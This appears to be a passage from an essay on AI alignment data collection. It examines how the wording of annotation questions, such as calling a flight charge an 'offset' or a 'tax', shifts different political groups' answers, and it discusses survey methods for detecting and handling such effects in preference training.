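A model that lists every reasonable answer may make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but this would bring the wording effect back. With equal numbers from each party, the reported share of people choosing the costlier ticket would be 62% or 42%, depending on the label in the survey. The model's answer also has to include some word for the charge, and Republican users may react to that word as the participants did.

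### Steering and matching a population

A steerable model answers from a chosen viewpoint, such as a political group, a school of philosophy or a single value. A model steered towards Republicans' most common choice would recommend the costlier ticket if trained on the "offset" data and the cheaper one if trained on the "tax" data. Either model would appear faithful in a test that used the same label as its training data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model can change its answers when told whom to represent and still represent them badly.

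Steering a model towards a written ethical framework is safer than steering it towards a group's views, because developers can compare the model's answers with the text. Steering towards a group also risks stereotyping its members. About a quarter of Republicans accepted the charge even when it was called a tax, and a model that gives "the Republican answer" leaves them out. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns more generally that methods meant to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

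Distributional pluralism avoids that problem by matching how often people give each answer:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it. Matching P_M to P_H copies any wording effect in full. A wording effect can also make a model seem to represent the wrong group. A model that picked the costlier ticket 58% of the time would match Republicans exactly on a benchmark that used the word "offset". If the benchmark used "tax" instead, the model would be 32 points away from Republicans and only four from Democrats.

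When researchers want a model to predict how people will answer a planned survey, the model should reproduce the wording effect, so that its predictions change with the word "tax" as people's answers do. It is a mistake to leave the label out of x, or to collect answers under one wording and treat them as the group's general view.

### Group-specific models and the worst-off group

Separate reward models also copy each party's full reaction to the label. Newer methods need less data for each group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples of its preferences. If all those examples came from one questionnaire, its wording could strongly affect how the model represents the group.

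Other methods protect whichever group the model serves worst. One example, given in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), is MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for that group instead of the population average. Republicans had the lowest reward for the costlier ticket under both labels (0.32 under "offset" and −1.05 under "tax"), so their reaction to one word could decide the recommendation for everyone. If the cheaper ticket has a reward of zero for every party and there is no drift penalty, MaxMin-RLHF always recommends the costlier ticket under "offset" and never under "tax".

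Setting the cheaper ticket's reward to zero is arbitrary, because people's choices reveal only differences in reward. Xu and colleagues also describe minority regret, which is how much a group loses compared with having a model built for it, and this depends only on those differences. Under "tax", if a model recommends the more expensive ticket with probability p, Republicans lose 1.05p and Democrats lose 0.49(1 − p). The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.32. Under "offset", every party prefers the more expensive ticket on average, so the model can always recommend it with no regret for any party.

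| Approach | Trained on "offset" answers | Trained on "tax" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers, 20% threshold | Presents both tickets | Presents both tickets |
| Steering to Republicans' most common choice | Costlier ticket | Cheaper ticket |
| Matching the Republican distribution | Costlier ticket 58% of the time | Costlier ticket 26% of the time |
| Reward model for Republicans | Costlier ticket scores 0.32 higher | Costlier ticket scores 1.05 lower |
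| Smallest possible regret for the worst-off party | Costlier ticket always | Costlier ticket 32% of the time |

Presenting the range of answers is least affected by question wording because it depends only on whether each view has enough support. But it is also the least useful approach when someone wants a short answer or a decision. Protecting the worst-off group works badly in this case because the group with the lowest reward is also the most sensitive to wording. It would work better if the most sensitive group were not the worst off.

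### The case for removing the effect

These changes are harmful only if the wording effect is a distortion. People who consider it one usually appeal to description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* reports that Tversky and Kahneman considered this principle "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in theories of rational choice. Someone who would pay for the offset in Study 2 but refuse an otherwise identical tax doesn't seem to have a stable view about the tickets themselves.

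Another reason to remove the effect in AI training is that people who later ask a chatbot about flights never saw the question annotators answered, so its wording shouldn't determine the advice they get. If it does, whoever writes the question can make a group appear to hold views it doesn't hold, even unintentionally.

### Information carried by a frame

Sher and McKenzie reply that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. People are more likely to mention a research team's "success rate" if the team is generally impressive, and its "failure rate" if it isn't. A listener who rates the team higher after hearing about its success rate may be sensibly inferring that the speaker thinks well of the team.

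Experiments support this explanation. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) reports that people judge a basketball player to be above average when they read the percentage of shots he made instead of the percentage he missed. When researchers blocked such inferences, the framing effect weakened. Most of this evidence concerns descriptions of a single quality. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether the argument also covers problems such as the choice between lives saved and lives lost.

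The inference can also affect groups differently. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 Americans a report saying either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. The first version implies that boys set the standard. Participants then said which sex was naturally better at maths and which part of the report had influenced them most.

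Among people who didn't cite the comparison as an influence, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who were better at detecting such hints in a separate test were more likely to choose the group that the sentence treated as the standard. In a second experiment, which used groups without a stereotype about maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, citing the comparison did not reduce the effect. Holmes and colleagues conclude that some people notice the implied stereotype and reject it. In their earlier research, the people who cited the comparison were disproportionately women and liberals. Two groups could therefore react differently to the same wording because one distrusts what it implies.

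This is a good reply to the charge that annotators are irrational, but a reasonable inference can still be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues accept that cues can mislead. The researchers in the carbon study assigned the labels at random, so participants could learn nothing from the word "tax" about how their ticket differed from the one in the other condition. A developer may choose the word "harmful" just as arbitrarily.

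Annotators may also infer something about the developer rather than the answers. In one experiment described by McKenzie and colleagues, people who read that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to think those policymakers favoured donation. Similarly, an annotator asked which reply is "less harmful" could conclude that the developer wants caution and choose the more cautious reply.

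### Values attached to a word

A group's associations with a word can be part of its values. Some Republicans object to taxes because they oppose compulsory payments or distrust government spending. Removing the entire effect of the word "tax" from their answers would remove this objection too, and the adjusted data would misrepresent what they prefer.

This reply is strongest when the charge is a tax. A model asked about a proposed carbon tax should take account of people's objections to taxes, so the answers to the "tax" wording are more relevant. For a voluntary offset, those objections may be irrelevant. The developer therefore has to decide what the training data should be about before deciding which answers are distorted.

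A third reply is that people often construct their preferences while answering, as *The construction of preference* (1995) describes, so subtracting the word's effect may not reveal a preference that Republicans already had. McKenzie and colleagues point out that constructed preferences can still be consistent, so not every answer is arbitrary. For example, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to pay under both labels, but whether most Republicans would pay depends on the label. The difference between the parties is a better basis for training than the majority answer among Republicans.

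### People who choose the same way under both wordings

Goldin and Reck offer a way to estimate preferences without deciding which wording is neutral. They rely on people who would make the same choice under either wording. Each participant in Study 2 saw only one label, but researchers can still estimate how many people would have chosen differently under the other label and what the rest preferred.

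Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The wording does not change which option people actually prefer.
- Chance, or something equivalent to it, determines who sees which wording.
- People who would choose the same option under both wordings prefer that option.
- Nobody moves in the opposite direction to the overall effect.

If these assumptions hold, the 26% of Republicans who chose the costlier ticket under "tax" would also have chosen it under "offset", and the 42% who chose the cheaper ticket under "offset" would also have chosen it under "tax". The other 32% would have chosen the costlier ticket only under "offset". Among the 68% who would have chosen the same ticket under either wording, about 38% (26/68) preferred the costlier one.

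| | Costlier ticket under both labels | Cheaper ticket under both labels | Moved by the label | Unmoved people who prefer the costlier ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62% | 36% | 2% | 63% (62 of 98) |
| Independents | 37% | 37% | 26% | 50% (37 of 74) |
| Republicans | 26% | 42% | 32% | 38% (26 of 68) |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans whom the label doesn't affect is 25 points, compared with overall gaps of 6 points under "offset" and 36 under "tax". With the party mix from Study 1, the standard error of the 25-point estimate is about nine points. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a real difference remains in this group.

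Some people may have moved the other way. In Study 2, Democrats tended to list more thoughts in favour of the charge when it was called a tax than when it was called an offset (p = .09), so "tax" may have attracted a few of them. The method would wrongly count these people as unmoved and pull its estimates towards 50%. The true share would then be below 38% for unmoved Republicans and above 63% for unmoved Democrats, so the gap between them would be larger than 25 points.

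The 38% covers only Republicans whose answers did not depend on the wording. To apply it to all Republicans, a developer must assume that 38% of the others also prefer the costlier ticket. The share among all Republicans is 26% if none of the others do and 58% if all of them do. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence and expect it to fail in many cases. For instance, people with weak preferences may be easier to sway and may also lean more towards one option. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

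A weaker assumption is that people whose answers change with the wording have the same preferences as people whose answers don't, if they are alike in measured ways, such as education or income. Researchers could also randomly vary something that makes people easier to sway without changing what they want, such as time pressure. They could then learn the preferences of people who are consistent only when they have time to think. But if the people swayed by wording have no preferences, there is nothing to infer about them, and researchers can learn no more than the 38%.

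The method also can't determine whether a label carries information or expresses a value, because its first assumption rules out both possibilities. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it isn't a frame. If "tax" changes what Republicans want in the same way, those who switched are not inconsistent.

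Averaging the two wordings is simpler but gives a different answer. If half of Republicans see each label, 42% choose the more expensive ticket. The people who follow the label split evenly, which pulls the result towards 50%. Goldin and Reck note that this could matter in a referendum that needs a supermajority.

### What annotators are there to do

The right wording also depends on why a developer is consulting annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to assess, provide independent evidence, or exercise some authority over what the system does. Developers often mix these roles without saying so.

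In the first role, annotators should answer as the designers would. Coyne places InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project, in this category because its designers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also selected annotators partly for agreement with their own judgments. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" The annotators' job then includes inferring what the developer wants, and a party gap caused by the word "tax" is an error relative to the company's policy.

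Evidence can be about facts or about a community's views. If the question is which ticket leads to lower emissions, the wording shouldn't hint at the answer, and any effect of the label is an error. If the question is what a community thinks of a carbon tax, annotators need to see the term the community would see, and the effect of that term is part of what the developer is trying to measure. Coyne also advises against reducing the answers to a majority verdict in this case, because the developer is trying to estimate the spread of opinion.

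Annotators with authority help decide what the system should do, a role Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on being representative of the public and independent of the designers. Coyne argues that designers undermine this independence if they remove annotators who disagree with them. Designers would also undermine it by choosing a word that produces the result they prefer, even if every annotator's vote counted equally. The question should therefore describe the actual decision in terms that people on different sides accept as fair.

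Coyne recommends that annotators extend the designers' judgment on matters of style, give evidence about factual accuracy and offensiveness, and exercise authority on political controversies. This is more sensible than looking for one neutral wording, but it requires developers to be clear about which role annotators have in each task. InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard to apply.

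Groups can appear to have different values if they interpret an ambiguous question differently. Lerner and colleagues compared asking annotators for their own view with asking them to predict the average American's. If a question about fairness didn't make clear which to give, older and younger annotators could appear to disagree because one group gave their own view and the other predicted the average American's.

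### Mistaking a real disagreement for an artifact

Developers who know about wording effects may dismiss disagreement too quickly. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two preference datasets and concluded that most came from individual taste or different readings of the user's request. Annotators disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Among the disagreements the researchers classified, length was a factor in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%.

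This is good evidence that disagreement is more than carelessness. It doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if the question changed, because the researchers classified features of the requests and answers but didn't vary the annotation instrument. Xu and colleagues argue that preserving legitimate disagreement is valuable in itself, but accept that it is hard to separate from error in practice. A gap caused by wording is especially hard to classify as one or the other, since an annotator can read the question correctly and still react to one of its words.

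In the carbon example, a developer who treats "offset" as neutral would raise the Republican figure from 26% to 58%. If the answers under "tax" were the real ones, the developer would record 32 out of every 100 Republicans as wanting a ticket they had rejected. Keeping the 26% would be an equally large error if "offset" was the better word. But wrongly using the 58% would also remove the group's objection from the data, so later users and researchers might never learn of it.

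Treating the least sensitive group as the standard is also risky. Democrats' choices hardly changed between the labels, but a group can make the same mistake under both wordings. A group that reacts to a word may also understand something that others miss. Coyne points to the argument that sometimes only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If annotators from one minority object to a phrase because they recognise it as an insult, a test would show a group-dependent wording effect, and "correcting" it would remove the most informed judgments.

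Wording effects are also harder to measure reliably in small minority samples. Suppose 20 annotators from a small group answer under each of two wordings, and the true rate of choosing A is 50% under both. Chance alone would make the two results differ by at least 20 percentage points about a quarter of the time. A developer could easily mistake this difference for an effect of wording on the group's views.

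A developer therefore needs evidence that a gap between groups changes with the wording before calling it an artifact, and should remove only the part that changes. If it is unclear which wording reflects a group's view, presenting both positions does less harm than choosing one for the group. In the airline ticket example, the model could explain why people disagree about paying the charge without telling Republican users which ticket Republicans prefer.

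## Designing the annotator pool and the questions together

Developers who want to know whether a gap between groups comes from the question's wording have to plan before they collect data. They need to recruit enough annotators from each group and randomly vary the wording within each group. If they balance the pool but don't vary the question, the wording effect remains and can grow.

### Quotas and weights

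A quota fixes how many annotators a developer recruits from each group. Weighting restores the balance afterwards by counting some people's labels more than others'. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give everyone in group s the standard survey weight

w(s) = P(s) / S(s)

where P(s) is the group's share of the population and S(s) is its share of the annotators. If one group makes up two thirds of the annotators but half of the population, its weight is 0.75 and the other group's is 1.5. Only the ratio matters, so a developer can get the same result by using the second group's labels twice.

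Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment. They simulated two types of annotator, one more likely to call a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on pools with too few of this stricter type. The classifiers' predicted probabilities were less accurate than those from a balanced pool, and the error grew with the difference between the types. Duplicating the stricter type's labels brought the error back to about the level of the balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication helped only on the tweets that most divided annotators. The simulation was a favourable test because the researchers knew each annotator's type and the types differed in no other way. In practice, weights reduce bias only if the traits used to calculate them are related to the labels.

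Suppose that 70% of the annotators in the airline-ticket example are Democrats and 30% are Republicans, while the population is evenly split. Perfect weights would correct this imbalance, but they would not remove the effect of the question's wording.

| Share choosing the costlier ticket | "Offset" | "Tax" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| With weights | 61% | 44% | 17 points |

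The weights correctly estimate how an evenly split population would answer each question. But they give more influence to the party that reacted to the word "tax", so the ranking of the tickets depends on the label. Without weights, the more expensive ticket ranked first under both labels.

Some methods of saving money on annotation could also concentrate the data on comparisons where wording affects answers most. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu and colleagues describe active learning, which selects the comparisons expected to improve the reward model most. Other things being equal, these are the comparisons for which the model predicts a nearly even split. A wording that shifts answers by 0.4 in log-odds moves a 50% share to 60%, but a 90% share only to 93%. Some versions also choose which annotators to ask, which can upset the quotas. A developer who uses these methods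 should therefore set aside some comparisons and assign them at random.

### Randomising the wording within groups

In a split-ballot design for preference data, the developer randomly assigns annotators to different versions of the question, separately within each group, and stores the version with every label. The simplest analysis then fits

log-odds of choosing A = a + b·group + c·wording + d·(group × wording)

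with group and wording each coded as 0 or 1. Here b is the gap between the groups under the first wording, c is the effect of the second wording on the first group, and d is how much more the wording moves the second group. With Democrats and "offset" coded as 0 and Republicans and "tax" coded as 1, the carbon experiment gives c = −0.09 and d = −1.28. When the data cover many pairs of answers, A has to mean something consistent, such as the more cautious answer. Otherwise a wording that favours caution would push some choices towards A and others away from it, and the effect would cancel out.

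The test for a group-dependent effect is whether d differs from zero. Testing each group separately doesn't show this, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are nearly the same size.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) came close to this design. Its 104 annotators rated the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated, and half were recruited because they had none. Some annotators talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic before rating the posts. The conversation raised harm ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points among annotators with direct experience and by 0.40 among those without it.

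Munir and colleagues describe the effect as larger in the second group, but they tested the groups separately. Their p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.12 for each effect, so the difference of 0.12 between the effects has a standard error of about 0.17, and the true difference could easily be zero. These standard errors are optimistic because the tests treat each person's ten ratings as independent.

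On posts about gender, the conversation barely changed the average harm rating (2.94 without it and 2.88 with it), but it spread the ratings out, apparently by making some people stricter and others more lenient. The term d would reveal this pattern only if the people who became stricter and those who became more lenient tended to be in different comparison groups.

### How many annotators a test needs

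Suppose each person makes one choice, the two groups are the same size and the choices are split roughly evenly. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a test at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If δ is the effect as a proportion, the total number of people needed is

- 2.8² / δ² for an overall effect of wording
- 4 × 2.8² / δ² for a difference in that effect between the groups.

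The second number is four times the first because each group's effect comes from half the people, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again.

| Effect to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10-point overall effect | 784 |
| 10-point difference between groups | 3,136 |
| 5-point difference between groups | 12,544 |
| 30-point difference between groups, as in the carbon study | roughly 320 |

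(The last row uses the actual shares from Study 2, which vary slightly less than evenly split choices.)

A pilot just large enough to detect a wording's overall effect is therefore much too small to compare that effect across groups. If a wording moves one group by 15 points and the other by 5, the overall effect and the difference between groups are both 10 points. With 784 people, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect but only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference.

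Quotas are useful because unequal groups make the comparison less precise. If one group were 10% of the pool, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 8,700 people. A developer can instead recruit equal numbers from both groups for the test, then use weights to restore the population's proportions in the training data.

Annotators usually make many judgments, which reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it might seem. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than a judgment from someone new. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments by

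1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) applies the same formula to 480 ratings grouped under ten medical questions. With 48 ratings per question and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35, so the 480 ratings are worth about 143 independent ones.

If each annotator judges 50 items, detecting the 10-point difference between groups takes about 216 people when ρ is 0.05 and about 680 when it is 0.2. Extra items soon stop helping, because with ρ at 0.2, detecting the difference would still take about 630 people even if each judged an unlimited number of items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows the same pattern for ratings of summaries. When the number of ratings stayed fixed and the number of annotators varied between three and 75, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped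 sharply with few annotators.

Having many people judge a few items each is therefore better for this purpose. Developers who also want to model individual annotators face a trade-off, since Chen and colleagues found that short histories in PRISM gave poorly reproducible estimates of what each person valued.

Guarding against chance findings also requires more people. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the required sample from 3,136 to about 6,000. Choosing two or three comparisons in advance usually requires fewer people.

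Combinations of traits are harder still. Wallin and Huang give the example of a test question that works much the same way for both genders and for all language backgrounds, but differently for multilingual girls. Each combination may include few people, so some newer methods pull the estimates for small groups towards what gender and language would predict separately. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes unusual small groups look more typical than they are.

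### Asking the same person both questions

A developer can also show both wordings to everyone and compare each person's two answers. This removes stable differences between people, so the test needs fewer of them. If r is the correlation between a person's answers under the two wordings, detecting a difference between groups takes

2 × 2.8² × (1 − r) / δ²

people. With r at 0.6, a 10-point difference takes about 630 people instead of 3,136.

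The drawback is that some people may realise the questions are equivalent, as many of Stanovich and West's more able students apparently did with the disease problem, and others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Both reactions hide the wording effect. If one group notices the equivalence more often than another, the test will also show a false difference between them.

In their most thorough design, Ghafouri and colleagues show each annotator one wording per session, with days between sessions. They consider this cleaner than giving the wordings to different people, whose differences could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Randomly assigning people to wordings largely addresses this concern, because their differences then add noise rather than bias.

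Developers can compare wordings both between people and within them. Half of each group sees one wording first and half sees the other, then everyone switches a week later. The first session is a split ballot, unaffected by memory, and comparing the two sessions shows how many people changed their answers. If the wording effect is clearly smaller within people than in the first session, a likely reason is that they remembered their earlier answers.

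The two versions also have to ask the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair, but reject "accurate" paired with "accurate and complete" because the second version adds a criterion. They also accept a pair in which one version asks how harmful a prompt is and the other asks how dangerous it is. This pair is doubtful because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. If the change in wording affected two groups differently, the groups might just disagree about how much insults matter.

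### Criteria that groups read differently

A split ballot can't detect when one group reads every version of a question differently from other groups. Test designers call this problem differential item functioning. They look for it by asking several questions about the same quality, including some, called anchors, that they trust to work the same way in every group.

In an invented example, two groups answer four yes/no questions about a chatbot's responses. For simplicity, everyone within a group has the same opinion of the responses.

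| Question | Group 1, yes | Group 2, yes | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 70% | 61% | −0.4 |
| Is it clear? | 80% | 73% | −0.4 |
| Does it cover what the user asked? | 75% | 67% | −0.4 |
| Is it helpful? | 70% | 41% | −1.2 |

If the first three questions are good anchors, group 2 has a slightly lower opinion of the answers, by 0.4. The remaining 0.8 of the gap on "helpful" is specific to that word. A developer who asked only whether the answers were helpful would have overestimated the disagreement by a factor of three.

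Real annotators in the same group disagree, so analysts compare people who gave similar answers to the anchors. Wallin and Huang describe a standard method, a logistic regression that predicts the "helpful" answer from a person's score on the other questions, their group, and the product of the two. A group effect means one group is less likely to answer "helpful" at every score, and if the product also has an effect, the gap between groups changes with the score.

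Developers can combine this test with a split ballot by keeping the anchors fixed and varying only the wording of the fourth question. Suppose replacing "helpful" with "informative" reduces the difference from −1.2 to −0.4. A split ballot alone would show that the gap had changed, but not which version was closer to the groups' real difference. The anchors give developers a reason to prefer "informative", provided the anchors work the same way in both groups.

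Tests of measurement invariance extend this idea to all the questions at once, in stages. Analysts first check whether each question is equally strongly related to the underlying quality in every group (equal loadings). They then check whether people in every group need the same level of that quality to give a particular answer (equal thresholds, or equal intercepts for continuous scales). Comparing group averages requires both. A stricter test checks whether answers contain the same amount of random variation in each group.

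*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) tested age groups this way. Its 170 annotators responded to a set of statements about one hateful and one neutral post, such as "This post encourages violence." The loadings and intercepts did not differ significantly between annotators aged 18–33 and older ones, but the amount of random variation did (p < .001). Sang and Stanton conclude that the scale is not invariant and that older people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the failed test compared how much answers varied, not their average level.

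The tests that passed are weak evidence too, because the older group had only 27 annotators and the model estimated 49 quantities for each group. The researchers also changed the wording slightly after the first 50 participants and analysed everyone together, which could have affected the comparison.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) used much larger samples, from four American surveys conducted in 2008 and 2016. Researchers often measure authoritarianism by asking people, for example, whether independence or respect for elders matters more in a child. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on this scale, although they tend to hold more egalitarian political views. One explanation is that "respect for elders" may express a family norm instead of a belief in hierarchy. Zheng found that the loadings were similar for both groups but the thresholds differed.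 Correcting for this reduced the gap, but most of the surveys still showed higher authoritarianism among Black respondents.

The corrected gap is only as reliable as the anchors, and these anchors are questionable. In three of the four surveys, they had different thresholds for Black and White respondents. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but in Wallin and Huang's analysis, putting the groups' averages on a common scale also requires equal thresholds. The anchors were also about other subjects, such as optimism or how warmly people felt towards Latinos and the alt-right, so they seem unlikely to reveal the groups' true levels of authoritarianism. Developers should choose anchors about the quality they are trying to measure.

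Some annotation projects already collect enough questions for these tests. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes a hate-speech dataset in which annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment. The dataset's creators used a statistical model to separate the severity of the comment from the leniency of the annotator. This adjustment puts strict and lenient annotators on a common scale, but it could also remove evidence that a group sincerely believes hateful comments are worse than others think.

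Statistical tests can show that a question works differently across groups without showing why. In cognitive interviews, annotators explain what they think a question means and how they reached their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people. Split evenly between two groups, that is five to ten per group, which is enough to discover a misreading but not to estimate how common it is. Sang and Stanton interviewed seven researchers before writing their statements, and ten experts helped to write and check them. Experts can catch ambiguities, but annotators from each group can better explain how they read the question.

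Translated instructions need similar checks. Commonly, a second translator translates the text back into the original language, which catches changes in meaning but may miss changes in tone. The developer can also randomly assign bilingual annotators to one language or the other, which separates the effect of the language from the effect of the country. The result may not apply to people who speak only one of the languages.

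### What the checks cost

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three tiers of checks.

| Tier | Main checks | Stated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items | 5–10% |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus two wordings for 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
| 3 | Repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, show people both wordings of some items, vary the order, test for differences between groups and interview annotators | 50% or more |

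They illustrate the costs with a $5,000 project in which five annotators give 2,000 ratings each. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250. Tier 2 adds 7–10% to the cost in this example, well below the stated range, partly because showing different wordings to different people requires no extra ratings. But the example allows just two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 pairs of wordings, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair. Checking that each pair is equivalent would take much longer, so the higher stated range seems more realistic.

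Five annotators are also far too few to compare groups. By the earlier calculation, 216 people judging 50 items each could detect a 10-point difference if ρ is 0.05. Their 10,800 ratings would be only slightly more than in the $5,000 project. Testing the annotators' question requires just two versions of one sentence, rather than 1,000 pairs of items. The main drawbacks are the expense of recruiting and training more people and the risk that half of the labels will come from a bad question.

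Using more annotators also makes it harder to measure each person's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. At a repetition rate of 5%, each annotator would have to judge at least 300 items. A project with hundreds of annotators would therefore have to pay for many more repeats or give up on reliable scores for individuals.

Cost is a convincing objection to using tier 3 in large-scale training, since Ghafouri and colleagues say it roughly doubles annotation costs, and to any attempt to detect five-point differences between groups. The objection is much weaker for a split ballot on one or two contested criteria, such as harm or political fairness, especially if the project already uses hundreds of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues reply to concerns about cost that even small checks are informative, although they accept that nobody knows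 how much checking is needed to improve the data noticeably.

Publishing the exact question with the labels takes almost no effort. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that there are few tools for checking how a company's stated goals for its models translate into data collection. If companies published their questions, others could at least test the wording.

### Options after finding an effect

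If a developer decides that a group-dependent effect is a distortion and not part of what the group values, the simplest response is to rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing a broad term such as "high quality" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. This assumes that some wording means the same thing to both groups, and the developer has to test the new version and collect new labels. Picking the version with the smallest gap between groups would be a mistake, because a vague question can hide a real disagreement.

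Averaging over several wordings avoids having to choose one, but it assumes that their effects cancel out. With equal numbers of answers under "offset" and "tax", 63% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans choose the costlier ticket, a gap of 21 points. If the developer added a third wording that had the same effect as "tax", the gap would grow to 26 points. The average therefore depends on which wordings the developer includes.

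Another option is to include the wording in the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised version of the Bradley–Terry model in which

log-odds of choosing A over B = vᵀΘ[φ(A) − φ(B)]

Here φ lists the features of an answer as numbers, v contains information about the annotator, and Θ is a table of weights that the model learns. A developer could add the wording, and its product with the group, to v. Suppose that caution is the only feature and its weight is

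0.2 + 0.1g + 0.5w + 0.4gw

where g is 1 for the second group and w is 1 when the question asks which answer is "less harmful" instead of "better". The groups then give caution weights of 0.2 and 0.3 under "better", and 0.7 and 1.2 under "less harmful". The model can separate these effects only if the developer varied the wording within both groups. The developer also still has to choose a value of w whenever the model scores a new answer, which means deciding which question should count.

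Reporting the range of results across wordings requires the fewest assumptions. In the carbon example, the developer would report that 62–64% of Democrats and 26–58% of Republicans chose the more expensive ticket. The range covers only the wordings tested, and it doesn't provide the single score that most training methods require. But a developer can train one reward model per wording and treat a pair of answers as unresolved if the models rank them differently.

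Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest removing annotators who answer inconsistently, or giving their annotations less weight. Applying this to people whose answers change with the wording could undo the quotas. Goldin and Reck's method implies that about 98% of Democrats but only 68% of Republicans would have chosen the same ticket under both labels. Keeping only those people would make an evenly split pool 59% Democratic. Filtering is safe only if sensitivity to wording is unrelated to both group and preference, and a wording effect that differs between groups is evidence that this condition fails.
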